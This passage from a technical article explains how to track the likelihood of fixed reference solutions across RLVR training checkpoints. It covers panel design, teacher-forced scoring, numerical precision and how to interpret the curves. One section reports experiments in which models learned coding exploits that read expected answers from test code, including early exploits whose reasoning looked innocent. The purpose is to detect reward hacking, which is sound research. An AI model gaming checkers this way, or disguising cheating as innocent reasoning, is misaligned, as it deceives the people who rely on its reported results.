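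Human write-ups have a similar problem. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) found that two chat models gave human-written answers higher perplexity than answers written by language models. If this difference stayed constant, it would cancel when drift is measured from the starting value, but training can change it. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports that instruction tuning widened the gap between human and model text in at least 18 of 22 combinations of model family and dataset. The size of this effect may not carry over from creative writing to mathematics, but a human proof could lose likelihood for the same reason.

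Text from another model can be just as unlikely under the model being tracked. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared five-word openings meant to get a model to cheat on coding problems. Openings from a fine-tuned copy of the same model had an average log-probability of −15.8, and openings from a different model family had −44.5. The two kinds led to cheating about equally often, in 4.1% and 3.8% of attempts.

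| Source | Likelihood at the start | Movement to expect from the source alone | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model samples | High | Down, apart from gains in accuracy | Default for all pairs |
| Late-checkpoint samples | Often high | Up | What the policy moved towards |
| Solver | Often low, especially in the opening | Depends on the template | Solutions the model never samples |
| Human write-ups | Usually low | Down if training favours model-like prose | Standard methods |
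| Another model | Varies with the author | Follows changes in style | Hard problems and exploits |

### Which prompts

Training on other prompts can change the likelihood of a reference solution to a held-out prompt, but a solution to a training prompt is also affected by updates on that prompt itself. Published probe sets use different kinds of prompts, which makes their likelihood curves hard to compare. Ren and Sutherland's main set and Nguyen and colleagues' set use training prompts, while *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* uses held-out problems.

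A panel with both training and held-out prompts can separate the direct effect of training on a prompt from spillover from other prompts, provided that the two sets have similar topics, solution lengths and base-model success rates. The change in likelihood on held-out prompts estimates the spillover, and any extra change on training prompts estimates the direct effect. Ren built a second probe set from test prompts for this purpose. The two sets should have separate curves, because an average would depend on the panel's mix of prompts.

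The prompts also need to be problems that the base model solves only some of the time, so that its samples include both correct and incorrect solutions. Harder problems can go in a separate file with solutions from another source, but differences between that file and the main panel could then come from either the problems' difficulty or the solutions' source.

### Pairs, mismatches and paraphrases

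Running the training reward function on two correct solutions is the simplest way to check that they earn the same total reward. The solutions should also use different methods, or comparing them will measure only a preference between wordings. Different methods are easiest to confirm on tasks like those of d'Aliberti and colleagues, where a checker identifies the method.

The two solutions in a pair should have similar lengths. If training raises the log-probability of ordinary mathematical prose by 0.01 nats per token, a 200-token solution gains 2 nats and a 400-token solution gains 4. The pair log-ratio then moves by 2 nats even if the policy's preference between the methods has not changed.

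Incorrect solutions should have the same length and format as the correct ones. Otherwise, a rise in the likelihood of all boxed answers, for example, could be mistaken for a rise specific to correct solutions. Some incorrect solutions should be nearly correct, to show the side effects of negative gradients, and others should be wrong from the start.

Paraphrases of a single solution control for wording. If the likelihoods of two versions of the same argument diverge as much as those of two different arguments, the panel gives no evidence that the model's preferred method has changed. Ren and Sutherland used some variants that kept the meaning but changed the words, and others that kept the format but changed the meaning. The second kind shows how much of a change in likelihood comes from the format alone.

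Paraphrasing a text with a language model can itself raise the text's likelihood. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), GPT-5.4 rewrote personal narratives, and their average perplexity under GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, fell from 22.8 to 17.7. That is a difference of roughly 0.25 nats per token, or about 50 nats over a 200-token text. It is therefore better to compare two paraphrases by the same model than to compare a paraphrase with the original. Another option is to compare two base-model samples that follow the same steps in different words.

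### Solutions accepted for a bad reason

A checker can also accept an unwanted solution, such as a program that reads the expected answer out of the test code. Comparing the likelihood of such an exploit with that of an honest solution across checkpoints shows whether the policy is moving towards cheating.

EleutherAI built a suitable testbed of 1,200 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has a checker that is vulnerable only to it, and a secure checker resists them all. An exploit passes the vulnerable checker but fails the secure one, while an honest solution passes both. Running both checkers gives exact labels without anyone having to judge the model's intentions.

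The group then tested whether early measurements could predict which exploits a model would learn. For each kind of exploit, it fitted a trend to a measurement over the first few checkpoints and used the slope to predict whether the exploit rate would later exceed 10%. It scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a case where the exploit emerged is scored above one where it did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Predictions based on the log-probability of example exploits had an AUC of 0.50 with the earlier cut-off and 0.45 with the later one.

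These were bare exploits, placed directly after the prompt with no reasoning before them. The model was a reasoning model, which normally writes out its thoughts before it answers. A second method supplied plausible reasoning:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning.
2. Let the copy solve problems with reasoning, which its training did not directly touch.
3. Give the first words of that reasoning to the original model and let it continue.
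4. Estimate the natural exploit rate from how often the continuations cheat, weighting each by how likely the original model was to write the opening itself.

The trend in this estimate scored 0.90 and then 1.00. A panel should therefore store each exploit with reasoning that the model might plausibly write. EleutherAI warns that the prediction task was easy, with only 16 cases, most of which involved distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models that were not. The estimated rates were also too low by two to five orders of magnitude early in training.

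The estimates were low partly because early exploits mostly looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% of 192 exploits at checkpoint 44. A panel containing only exploits with openly scheming reasoning would miss the early kind, so it should also include exploits that follow innocent-looking reasoning.

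All of this comes from supervised fine-tuning of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. EleutherAI's earlier post *Investigating reward hacking* reported that exploits were harder than expected to elicit with reinforcement learning. Exploit panels still need to be tested in RLVR runs.

### Starting likelihood

An average over the whole panel can hide that some solutions become more likely while others become less likely. Nguyen and colleagues found that RLVR tended to improve performance on problems whose correct solutions were already likely under the base model and to worsen it on problems whose correct solutions were unlikely. Self-reinforcement should cause a similar split between solutions to the same problem. The remedy is to score all candidate solutions with the base model before training, sort those from each source into likelihood bands, and plot each band separately.

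Both the log-probability of a reference solution's exact text and the share of base-model samples that use the same method are worth recording. Self-reinforcement should depend mainly on this share. Pairs of methods with nearly equal shares are best for detecting sampling noise, and those with very unequal shares are best for detecting self-reinforcement.

The most likely band needs a check for repetitive text. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes an experiment that added a bonus for likelihood under a reference model to the reward. The average log-likelihood per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91 and the average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repetition. This result is also a good reason to keep panel likelihoods out of the reward.

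### Checking and freezing the files

The reward function supplies the first set of labels, and an independent check should confirm them. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* checked its solver-built solutions with a second solver, which shared no code with the first and produced the same solution sets on all 500 test problems.

Final-answer checkers can also accept a response that reaches the right number by bad reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* includes a hand check of 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one correct response had valid reasoning. Other correct responses to the same problems may not have, so a person should read the correct solutions in a panel. Any that rely on bad reasoning belong in the group of accepted but unwanted solutions.

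Duplicate solutions can be hard to spot. In Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, 4 × 7 and 7 × 4 are the same step, so two solutions that differ only in this way are a wording control. Converting each solution to a standard form before comparing the texts catches these duplicates.

Contamination means that held-out problems, or the reference solutions themselves, appear in the training data. To check for overlap in the public GRPO run, *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* identified each Countdown problem by its target and sorted input numbers. The study could not recover the exact training split, so it treated all 50,000 candidate examples as training data and removed the 15 of its 150 test problems that matched. Overlap with the base model's pretraining data is harder to rule out. A textbook proof may appear there, which would give the proof an unusually high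 starting likelihood.

The last step is to save the prompts, exact solution texts, labels, sources and random seed, along with a cryptographic hash of the files, which changes if anyone edits them. If an error turns up later, it is safest to publish results with and without the affected item. Quietly dropping solutions after seeing their curves would undo the benefit of choosing them in advance.

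### An example panel

A set of 200 problems, 100 from the training set and 100 held out, suits a mathematics run whose base model can already produce the required format. Each half contains 25 problems from each of four bands of base-model success rate: 10–30%, 30–50%, 50–70% and 70–90%.

For each candidate problem, the base model generates 256 responses at temperature 1. A method the model uses 3% of the time will almost certainly appear at least twice, and one it uses 1% of the time has a 73% chance of doing so. A problem qualifies if all eight places in the table can be filled with responses that have the same answer format and lengths within 10% of each other. If several responses are eligible for a place, one is picked at random.

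| Solutions per problem | Content | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | The more common method, in two wordings | With each other, for wording |
| 2 correct | A less common method, in two wordings | With the more common method, for drift |
| 2 incorrect | Near misses that follow the more common method until one wrong step | With the correct solutions they resemble |
| 2 incorrect | Wrong from the start | With the near misses, for drift among wrong answers |

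The panel has 1,600 solutions. Its correct solutions form 800 pairs that differ in method and 400 that differ only in wording. For each method pair, the log-ratio is the log-likelihood of the solution using the more common method minus that of the other solution, so self-reinforcement would increase it. If the log-ratios drift no further for method pairs than for wording pairs, differences in wording are enough to explain the drift.

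Pairs from the same problem share solutions, so the effective sample size is the number of problems. If average drift varies between problems with a standard deviation of 2 nats, the mean over the 100 held-out problems has a standard error of 0.2 nats, which is too large to detect a true average drift of 0.1 nats.

Requiring two methods excludes problems on which the base model already uses only one, so the results apply only to problems where the model's solutions could become less varied. Late-checkpoint samples from a pilot run, human write-ups and model-written paraphrases can go in separate files, each with its own curves. For a run on code, another file could hold 50 problems, each with one honest solution and one exploit, labelled using a vulnerable checker and a secure one.

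## Scoring the solutions at every checkpoint

Scoring a reference solution takes one forward pass through the model and no sampling. The hard part is keeping everything except the weights the same at every checkpoint, because changing the template or inference program can move a score as much as training does.

### The procedure

1. Fix the prompt template (the wording and markers around each problem) and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Save each prompt and solution as a list of token numbers, ending with the end-of-text token.
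2. Load a checkpoint and teacher-force every solution after its prompt.
3. Store the log-probability of each solution token.
4. Subtract the base model's log-probability for the same token.
5. Add up the differences for each solution, then subtract one solution's sum from the other's to get the drift of the pair.

```
for each checkpoint t, with t = 0 for the base model:
    load the weights of t
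    for each solution y with prompt x:
        logits = model(x followed by y)
        for each token i of y:
            score(t, y, i) = log_softmax(logits just before i) at token i

for each checkpoint t:
    for each solution y:
        change(t, y) = sum over i of (score(t, y, i) - score(0, y, i))
    for each pair a, b:
        drift(t, a, b) = change(t, a) - change(t, b)
```

The logits that predict a token come from the position before it, and an indexing mistake here makes every score wrong. A simple test is to score some of the base model's own samples and compare the results with the log-probabilities that the sampler recorded. The two should match apart from small numerical differences.

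Subtracting the base model's score removes whatever makes a text unlikely at both checkpoints, such as an unusual name. Subtracting one solution's sum from the other's then cancels the log Z(x) term, as in the zero-drift formula. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same cancellation in preference training, because its method can reconstruct the log-probability of a fixed response only up to a constant that depends on the prompt.

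The token scores for the example panel take up about 4 megabytes per checkpoint, so there is little reason to keep only the totals. Token scores can be used to compare a solution's opening with the rest, or to find the one token responsible for a sudden jump.

### Totals, means and perplexity

Suppose a 500-token solution gains 0.01 nats per token between the base model and a later checkpoint.

| Measure | Base model | Later checkpoint | Change |
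|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −150 | −145 | +5 nats |
| Mean per token | −0.300 | −0.290 | +0.010 nats |
| Perplexity | 1.350 | 1.336 | −1% |

The text has become about 148 times as likely, since e⁵ ≈ 148. The mean and the perplexity reflect the same change, but on most plots a rise in the mean from −0.300 to −0.290 would look flat.

Measuring drift requires each solution's total log-probability, not its per-token mean, because the zero-drift formula applies to the probabilities of whole responses. In the earlier five-response example, each correct response gained 0.57 nats with no drift. If one of them had 200 tokens and another 400, their per-token means would rise by 0.0029 and 0.0014 nats, and the difference would look like drift.

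General changes in style can still affect the difference between two solutions' total log-likelihoods when their lengths match to within 10%. Two solutions of about 600 tokens can differ by 60 tokens, so a gain of 0.01 nats per token would shift the difference by 0.6 nats. Plotting each pair's drift against its difference in length shows whether length is having this effect. The per-token mean is useful for comparing panels with different solution lengths. Perplexities should not be averaged across solutions, because the exponential gives the least likely texts most of the weight.

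### Templates, end tokens and sampling settings

A score depends on the exact prompt, so scores from two checkpoints are not comparable if the prompt template changed between them. Saving token IDs instead of text avoids another mismatch, because converting tokens to text and back can produce a different token sequence (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026, *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*).

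Without the end-of-text token, the score is the probability that a response begins with the solution, whether or not it continues afterwards. Training often changes where a model ends its response. If the probability of stopping after the answer falls from 0.9 to 0.5 because the model has learned to add a check, the end token's log-probability falls by 0.59 nats. It is worth including this token in the total and also plotting it separately.

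Sampling settings can distort scores much more. Temperature divides every logit by a number T before the softmax, and values below 1 make the most likely tokens more likely. The earlier 200-token solution, with a probability of 0.9 for each token, has a log-probability of −21 nats at temperature 1. If a single alternative token has the remaining 0.1 at each position, a temperature of 0.6 raises the log-probability to −5 nats. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p, and gives the rest zero probability. If one reference token falls outside that set, the solution's log-probability is minus infinity.

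Some inference engines report log-probabilities after applying temperature and top-p, so the reference solutions need to be scored at temperature 1 without top-p. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested accuracy at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, but generated new responses at temperature 1 without top-p to compare probabilities.

### Precision and the choice of weights

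Most language models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that stores only 7 bits of a number's fractional part. Neighbouring BF16 values are 2 apart near 300, so a total log-probability of −300 can be off by up to 1 nat. They are 0.125 apart near 20, a plausible size for a logit. The softmax and the sum of token log-probabilities should therefore use 32-bit numbers, although this does not undo rounding inside the network.

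FP16, another 16-bit format, has 10 fractional bits but a narrower range than BF16. Qi and colleagues generated responses to competition problems with an inference engine, then scored them again with a training engine that had the same weights. In BF16, the mismatch between the two engines' scores for a whole response grew with the response's length. The mismatch was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

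A run may also have two versions of each checkpoint. The optimiser updates a 32-bit master copy of the weights, and the system rounds it to BF16 to generate rollouts. Gao and Gao (2026) show in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* that the two can be far apart. BF16 values near a weight w are about |w|/128 apart, so the rounded weight stays the same until the updates add up to roughly half that distance. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, only 0.4–0.5% of the rounded weights changed at each step, and the rounded copy lagged the master by 50 to 150 steps.

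The log-probabilities of generated tokens differed between the master weights and their rounded copy by 0.10–0.16 nats on average in mathematics runs and by about 0.45 on logic puzzles. The usual check, which compares the training and inference engines, showed a difference of only about 0.01, but both engines used the rounded weights. In some runs the master was 12 to 50 percentage points less accurate than its rounded copy.

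The rounded copy is better to score, because it generated the rollouts and is usually what people deploy. Scoring the master at some checkpoints and the rounded copy at others would add a jump to the curve that training didn't cause.

### Batches and engines

Even with fixed weights and settings, a solution's score can depend on which other texts the model processes at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to the order of additions. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and in GPU programs that order depends partly on batch size. A solution's score may therefore change when it moves to a batch of a different size, although running the same batch twice gives identical results.

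The lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With GPU code that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, this code took 42 seconds instead of 26.

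Log-probabilities can differ more between two engines running the same weights. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yu, Zhao and colleagues compared Hugging Face Transformers, as the training engine, with vLLM, an inference engine. Across the 256 most likely next tokens at 6,000 positions, the differences in log-probability had a standard deviation of 0.079 nats for an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model and 0.336 nats for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Small rounding errors can change which subnetworks a token goes through. The two engines used the same subnetworks in all 24 layers at only 8% of positions.

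Disagreement is much smaller for tokens the model is sure of. In the mixture-of-experts model, the typical difference was about 0.1 nats for sampled tokens with a probability below 0.5 and about 0.00001 nats for those above 0.999. Numerical noise in a panel therefore comes mostly from uncertain tokens. The results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that most of the effect of training is also on these tokens, so leaving them out would remove signal along with noise.

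Engine differences can reverse the apparent direction of a change. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) checked past rollouts after each of the first ten updates of a run with mismatched engines. The log-probability had moved in the opposite direction to the advantage for 17.3% of tokens, compared with none when the two engines matched bit for bit.

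Li, Zhou and Lan separate numerical error from the effect of weight changes by scoring the sampler's weights a second time in the training engine. The difference between the two engines' scores for the same weights is numerical error, and the rest comes from changes in the weights. In their runs, the numerical error stayed roughly constant during training. If one engine scored the base model and another scored all later checkpoints, every measured change from the base model would include a roughly constant error, which would look like a shift that took place before the first saved checkpoint. The whole run should use the same engine, software version and GPU type for scoring, and the base model needs rescoring if any of them changes.

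### Measuring the noise floor

Rescoring a single checkpoint shows how much scores vary without any training:

1. Pick a checkpoint from the middle of the run.
2. Score the panel ten times, shuffling the solutions into new batches of different sizes each time.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of each pair's log-ratio over the ten passes, and that of the panel average.
4. Multiply by √2, because drift is the difference between two noisy scores.

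Shuffling is essential, since repeating identical batches would give identical scores and a noise floor of zero.

Suppose each token's error is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.02 nats. The standard deviation of the error is then about 0.5 nats for a 600-token solution and about 1 nat for a pair's drift. Averaging over 100 problems, with one pair from each, reduces the error in the drift to about 0.1 nats. Averaging does not shrink errors that are in the same direction. An error of +0.001 nats on every token adds 0.6 nats to every 600-token solution, though it cancels between two solutions of equal length.

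In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use repeated scoring to detect when a provider has changed a model without announcing it. They sent a one-letter prompt mixed with random traffic and recorded the log-probabilities of the first output token. They compared each of five open-weight models with itself 1,000 times to measure how large a difference chance could produce. With ten samples on each side of a comparison, the method could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning.

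A change that exceeds the noise floor is weak evidence of anything interesting, because nearly any update will produce one if the panel is large enough. The noise floor also leaves out differences between training runs, which can only be measured by repeating the training with different seeds.

### When to save checkpoints

Training can change a model a lot in its first few steps. In one of Gao and Gao's runs on logic puzzles, which used a rounding method that does not lose small updates, accuracy rose from 12% at step 0 to 51% at step 9 and 79% at step 19. Checkpoints every 100 steps would have missed this. For a run of 1,000 steps, a reasonable schedule is 0, 5, 10, 20, 40, 70, 100, 150 and 200, then every 100 steps, for a total of 17 checkpoints.

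Late checkpoints still matter, because self-reinforcement can keep widening the log-ratio after accuracy has nearly levelled off.

Flat stretches can also come from rounding. With ordinary rounding, accuracy on the same puzzles was only 22% at step 19. If the learning rate decays towards zero, the rounded weights can stop changing late in the run while the master copy keeps changing. Counting the rounded weights that differ between neighbouring checkpoints shows whether the policy could have changed.

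The BF16 weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes, so 17 checkpoints need about 240 gigabytes. Scoring the panel during training and then deleting the weights saves that space, but prevents correcting a scoring error or measuring the noise floor later.

### Paired differences and the bootstrap

Log-probabilities differ far more between solutions than they change for any one solution during training. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 80 nats across 100 problems, while their changes between two checkpoints have a standard deviation of only 2 nats. If each checkpoint were scored on a different set of 100 problems, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of 11 nats. Scoring the same solutions at both checkpoints and averaging the changes reduces the standard error to 0.2 nats.

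Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) make paired comparisons of this kind in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models on a text game in which the player must either keep trying a key that has failed or switch to another tool. They then compared each trained model's action probabilities with those of its base model at the same points in the game. After two failures with a reliable kind of lock, the average probability of switching, counting only those two options, rose from 56% to 77%, a shift of about 1 nat in the log-ratio. This shift isn't drift in the sense used here, because switching is the better choice at that point.

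Uncertainty in the panel average comes mainly from the choice of problems, which a bootstrap can estimate:

1. Average the drift of all the method pairs within each problem.
2. From the 100 held-out problems, draw 100 at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Average the drift over the drawn problems at every checkpoint.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages at each checkpoint as the interval.

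Training problems need a separate bootstrap. Using the same draws at every checkpoint keeps each problem's curve intact, so the bootstrap also gives intervals for the change between any two checkpoints.

Resampling solutions or pairs instead would make the intervals too narrow, because the four method pairs from each problem are not independent. If the drifts of two pairs from the same problem have a correlation of 0.5, the correct standard error is 1.6 times the value for 400 independent pairs. With a correlation of 1, it is 2 times that value.

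With 17 checkpoints, an interval also has many chances to exclude zero by luck. Choosing one main comparison before the run, such as the final checkpoint against the base model, avoids this.

### Cost compared with sampling

The main alternative to scoring a panel is to sample new responses at each checkpoint and sort them by method. For 200 problems, the costs compare as follows:

| | Panel | 256 samples per problem |
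|---|---|---|
| Texts per checkpoint | 1,600 | 51,200 |
| Tokens per text | 600 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per checkpoint | 0.96 million scored | 51 million generated |
| Tokens over 17 checkpoints | 16 million scored | 870 million generated |

The difference in time is larger than the 53-fold difference in tokens, because a model can score all the tokens of a known text in parallel but has to generate new ones one at a time. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 billion operations per token, so a GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations a second could score the panel's solutions in just over a minute, not counting the prompts and loading time. Even ten extra passes for the noise floor use less than a fifth of the tokens in one round of sampling. However, building the panel requires one round of sampling from the base model.

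Chauvin and colleagues found an even larger gap in their task. Each of their tests used 28 input tokens and 20 output tokens. A rival method that compares sampled text used about 29,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, and it was worse at detecting changed models.

Scoring can also measure changes in events too rare to count in samples. In some of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' training data, the right switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer. Reinforcement learning then cut the base model's small probability of making that switch by between a quarter and a half. At a rate of 1 in 232, a set of 256 samples would contain about one switch before training, so a fall by half would be impossible to see.

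Scoring a panel of reference solutions cannot reveal methods missing from the panel. Sampling solutions from the model at a few checkpoints can reveal them, and the same samples can provide pass@k estimates with their own confidence bands.

### Logging fresh rollouts instead

Training systems already calculate log-probabilities for the rollouts they train on, and recording them adds almost no overhead. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use these log-probabilities in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*. For each training question, they average the negative log-likelihood per token over eight new answers. They then rank checkpoints by their rewards on the questions where the model was least certain.

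Scoring fresh rollouts works for finding difficult questions, but it cannot measure drift because the texts change at every step. Suppose a policy starts with two correct solutions at 50% each, so the average log-probability of its rollouts is −0.69 nats. If training moves the split to either 90–10 or 10–90, the average rises to −0.33. With a fixed panel containing both solutions, the log-ratio of the first to the second would rise by 2.2 nats if the split moved to 90–10 and fall by 2.2 if it moved to 10–90.

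## Reading the likelihood curves

Reference solutions often become less likely during RLVR, even when they are correct and the model is improving on the problems they solve. Part of that fall is mathematically necessary, and part can come from changes in wording. A falling curve alone therefore does not show that the model is abandoning a method.

### Why base-model samples fall on average

As noted earlier, the log-probability of samples from the base model π₀ changes by −KL(π₀ ‖ π_t) on average, which is never positive. The derivation takes three steps:

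1. Sampling from the base model weights each response by π₀, so the average change is Σ π₀ log(π_t / π₀).
2. Turning the fraction upside down flips the sign and gives −Σ π₀ log(π₀ / π_t). By definition, this is −KL(π₀ ‖ π_t).
3. The average of a set of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. Here the average of π_t / π₀ is Σ π₀ × (π_t / π₀) = Σ π_t, which is at most 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

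*Heterogeneous Agentic Coevolution* (2026) gives the argument in step 3 for any two distributions. The average is zero only if the distributions are identical, so the mean drop of a base-model panel estimates the KL divergence from the base model to the checkpoint.

In the earlier example with five possible responses and β = 0.5, correct responses gain 0.57 nats and incorrect ones lose 1.43. Each kind makes up half of the base model's samples, so the average falls by 0.43 nats. Accuracy rises from 50% to 88%, with no drift.

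Correct samples can gain likelihood because training moves probability to them from incorrect responses. In the earlier example, where accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, correct samples can gain up to 0.69 nats on average, while incorrect ones must lose at least 1.10. The possible gain shrinks as the base model improves. If the base model already solves the problem 90% of the time, its correct samples can gain at most 0.11 nats.

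*From r to Q* (2024) uses the same identity to explain why chosen answers often become less likely during direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Developers commonly fine-tune the model on the chosen answers first, which makes those answers resemble samples from the starting model, so their average likelihood has to fall. In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts, chosen and rejected answers both became less likely after such fine-tuning, although the gap between them widened. Without the fine-tuning, the average likelihood showed little trend, and the chosen answers stayed above their starting likelihood.

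The identity also requires samples taken directly from the model. If they come from an altered distribution q, such as the base model at temperature 0.9, the average change is KL(q ‖ π₀) − KL(q ‖ π_t), which can be positive. For example, if every token of a 200-token solution is a choice between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, sampling at temperature 0.9 allows an average rise of up to about 0.5 nats. Dividing each log-probability by response length also breaks the identity, because it gives short responses more weight.

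### One text is not a method

A method's probability is the total probability of all the texts that use it. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, define the probability of a behaviour this way and estimate it by sampling responses and classifying them with a judge model. The probability of a single reference solution is only a lower bound on the probability of its method, and usually a very loose one.

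Suppose a method has a total probability of 10%, spread evenly over 10,000 wordings. Training raises the total to 20% but leaves only 1,000 of the wordings in use. Nine out of ten reference solutions for this method would fall to almost zero probability, and the tenth would become 20 times as likely, even though the method has become only twice as likely.

For a reference solution y that uses method m, the two effects add up:

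log π(y | x) = log P(m | x) + log π(y | m, x)

The first term is the log of the method's total probability, and the second is the log of the probability of this wording given the method. The change in the second term, averaged over base-model samples that use the method, is again minus a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. The average change in the samples' log-likelihood is therefore a lower bound on the change in log P(m). If the curve rises by more than the sampling error, the method has become more common. If it falls, the method may have become rarer, or the model may be wording it differently.

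Pair log-ratios remove only part of this problem. Drift measures the shift between methods if the wording of both has changed by the same amount, because the change cancels, but if the model has reworded one method more than the other, the difference looks like a shift between methods. Comparing two old wordings of the same method helps, but it misses a new opening phrase that lowers the probability of both wordings equally. Sampling from the two checkpoints and counting how often each method appears tests for a shift directly.

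### Base-model texts over full runs

Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 40,000 mathematics problems for 500 GRPO steps, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Their panel contained four base-model responses to each training prompt. The log-likelihood of the correct responses in the panel declined as average accuracy on four test benchmarks rose. The log-likelihoods of the panel responses also changed more with each update as training went on. After about 300 steps, pass@256 on the benchmarks fell below the base model's.

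The same trends appeared in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and interference between problems was stronger in the larger Qwen model. GRPO's clipping rule did not prevent this interference. Over training, probability ratios outside the permitted range stayed stable on the training batch but grew on the panel, which the rule does not cover.

In a second analysis, Nguyen and colleagues drew 16 responses per test problem and measured their perplexity. Base-model responses, whether right or wrong, became less likely under later checkpoints, while the checkpoints' own responses became increasingly likely under the base model. The policy was therefore concentrating on responses that were already likely under the base model.

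The identity requires the average likelihood of all base-model responses to fall, but it applies only approximately here because the training panel used a temperature of 0.9 and the curves show per-token averages. It doesn't require the likelihood of correct responses to fall, though a very small change can make that happen. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 58.8% to 72.7%. On a problem with those success rates, the log-likelihood of correct base-model solutions could rise by at most 0.21 nats on average. A change in style that lowers the log-likelihood by 0.001 nats per token would cancel that gain over about 210 tokens. A fall for correct responses therefore shows that probability moved among correct texts, but not whether the solution methods changed.

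Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing Python code and others in ordinary language. Nguyen and colleagues tracked this choice of method separately, by checking whether each response contained the word "python". They found that the models switched almost entirely to ordinary language, which was more accurate on the training problems at the start, so the switch is partly a response to the reward and not pure drift. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, code had been more accurate, and losing it hurt performance.

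Nguyen and colleagues also compared pairs of checkpoints from the same run, measuring how much the likelihood of correct solutions to test problems fell from the earlier checkpoint to the later one, and how much pass@128 changed. The two were strongly correlated on all four benchmarks. Because the model never trained on the test problems, the likelihood changes must have come through shared weights, as in the influence formula. However, two quantities that both fall over a run will correlate even if neither affects the other, and checkpoints further apart will tend to differ more in both. Comparing only pairs the same number of steps apart, across several seeds, would be a stronger test.

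Changing the training method gives some causal evidence. Nguyen and colleagues' alternative, SELF, trains only on problems that the model's most likely response fails to solve. It also penalises KL(π₀ ‖ π_t), which the mean drop of a base-model panel estimates. SELF reduced the interference. On Minerva, pass@256 was 70.7% for the 1.5-billion-parameter base model, 65.1% after GRPO and 68.8% after SELF. These results fit the view that preserving old solutions protects coverage, but SELF changes both the training problems and the penalty, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

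The shape of a likelihood curve is also informative. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used teacher forcing to score a fixed set of base-model reasoning texts throughout training, then fitted a straight line to each token's log-probability. R², the share of a curve's variance that the line accounts for, clustered near 0.8. The near-linear trend appeared in 13 settings, which covered several algorithms and models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Tokens such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while "earlier" and "alternatively" became less likely. Shifts in the probability of such words can change a reference solution's likelihood even if the probability of its mathematical steps stays the same.

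Wang and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the straight lines. The weights still changed linearly with a learning rate ten times higher, with a simpler optimiser than AdamW, and without supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They argue that rewards for final answers are so noisy that most token-level updates cancel out, leaving a nearly constant push towards patterns common in successful responses.

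A straight line is therefore an ordinary result, and a sudden change of slope deserves a closer look. But an R² of 0.8 is a lenient standard for linearity. A curve that follows 1 − e^(−3s), where s runs from 0 to 1 over training, makes 82% of its total change in the first half and still has an R² of 0.88. A high R² therefore does not rule out rapid early change or a late plateau, both of which matter for choosing checkpoints.

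### Where the likelihood fell in Countdown

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* examines where in a solution the model loses alternatives. The study uses Countdown puzzles because a solver can list all their solutions. It groups the solutions into families by their first number and operation. For example, when the goal is to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, one family begins with "4 ×" and another with "5 −". The 150 test problems have 379 families in total, or about 2.5 per problem.

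The study covers two runs. The first trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. The second trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO, and its checkpoints are public. Below, coverage means the share of a problem's distinct valid solutions that appear in 320 samples.

| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
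|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 25 | 0.005 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
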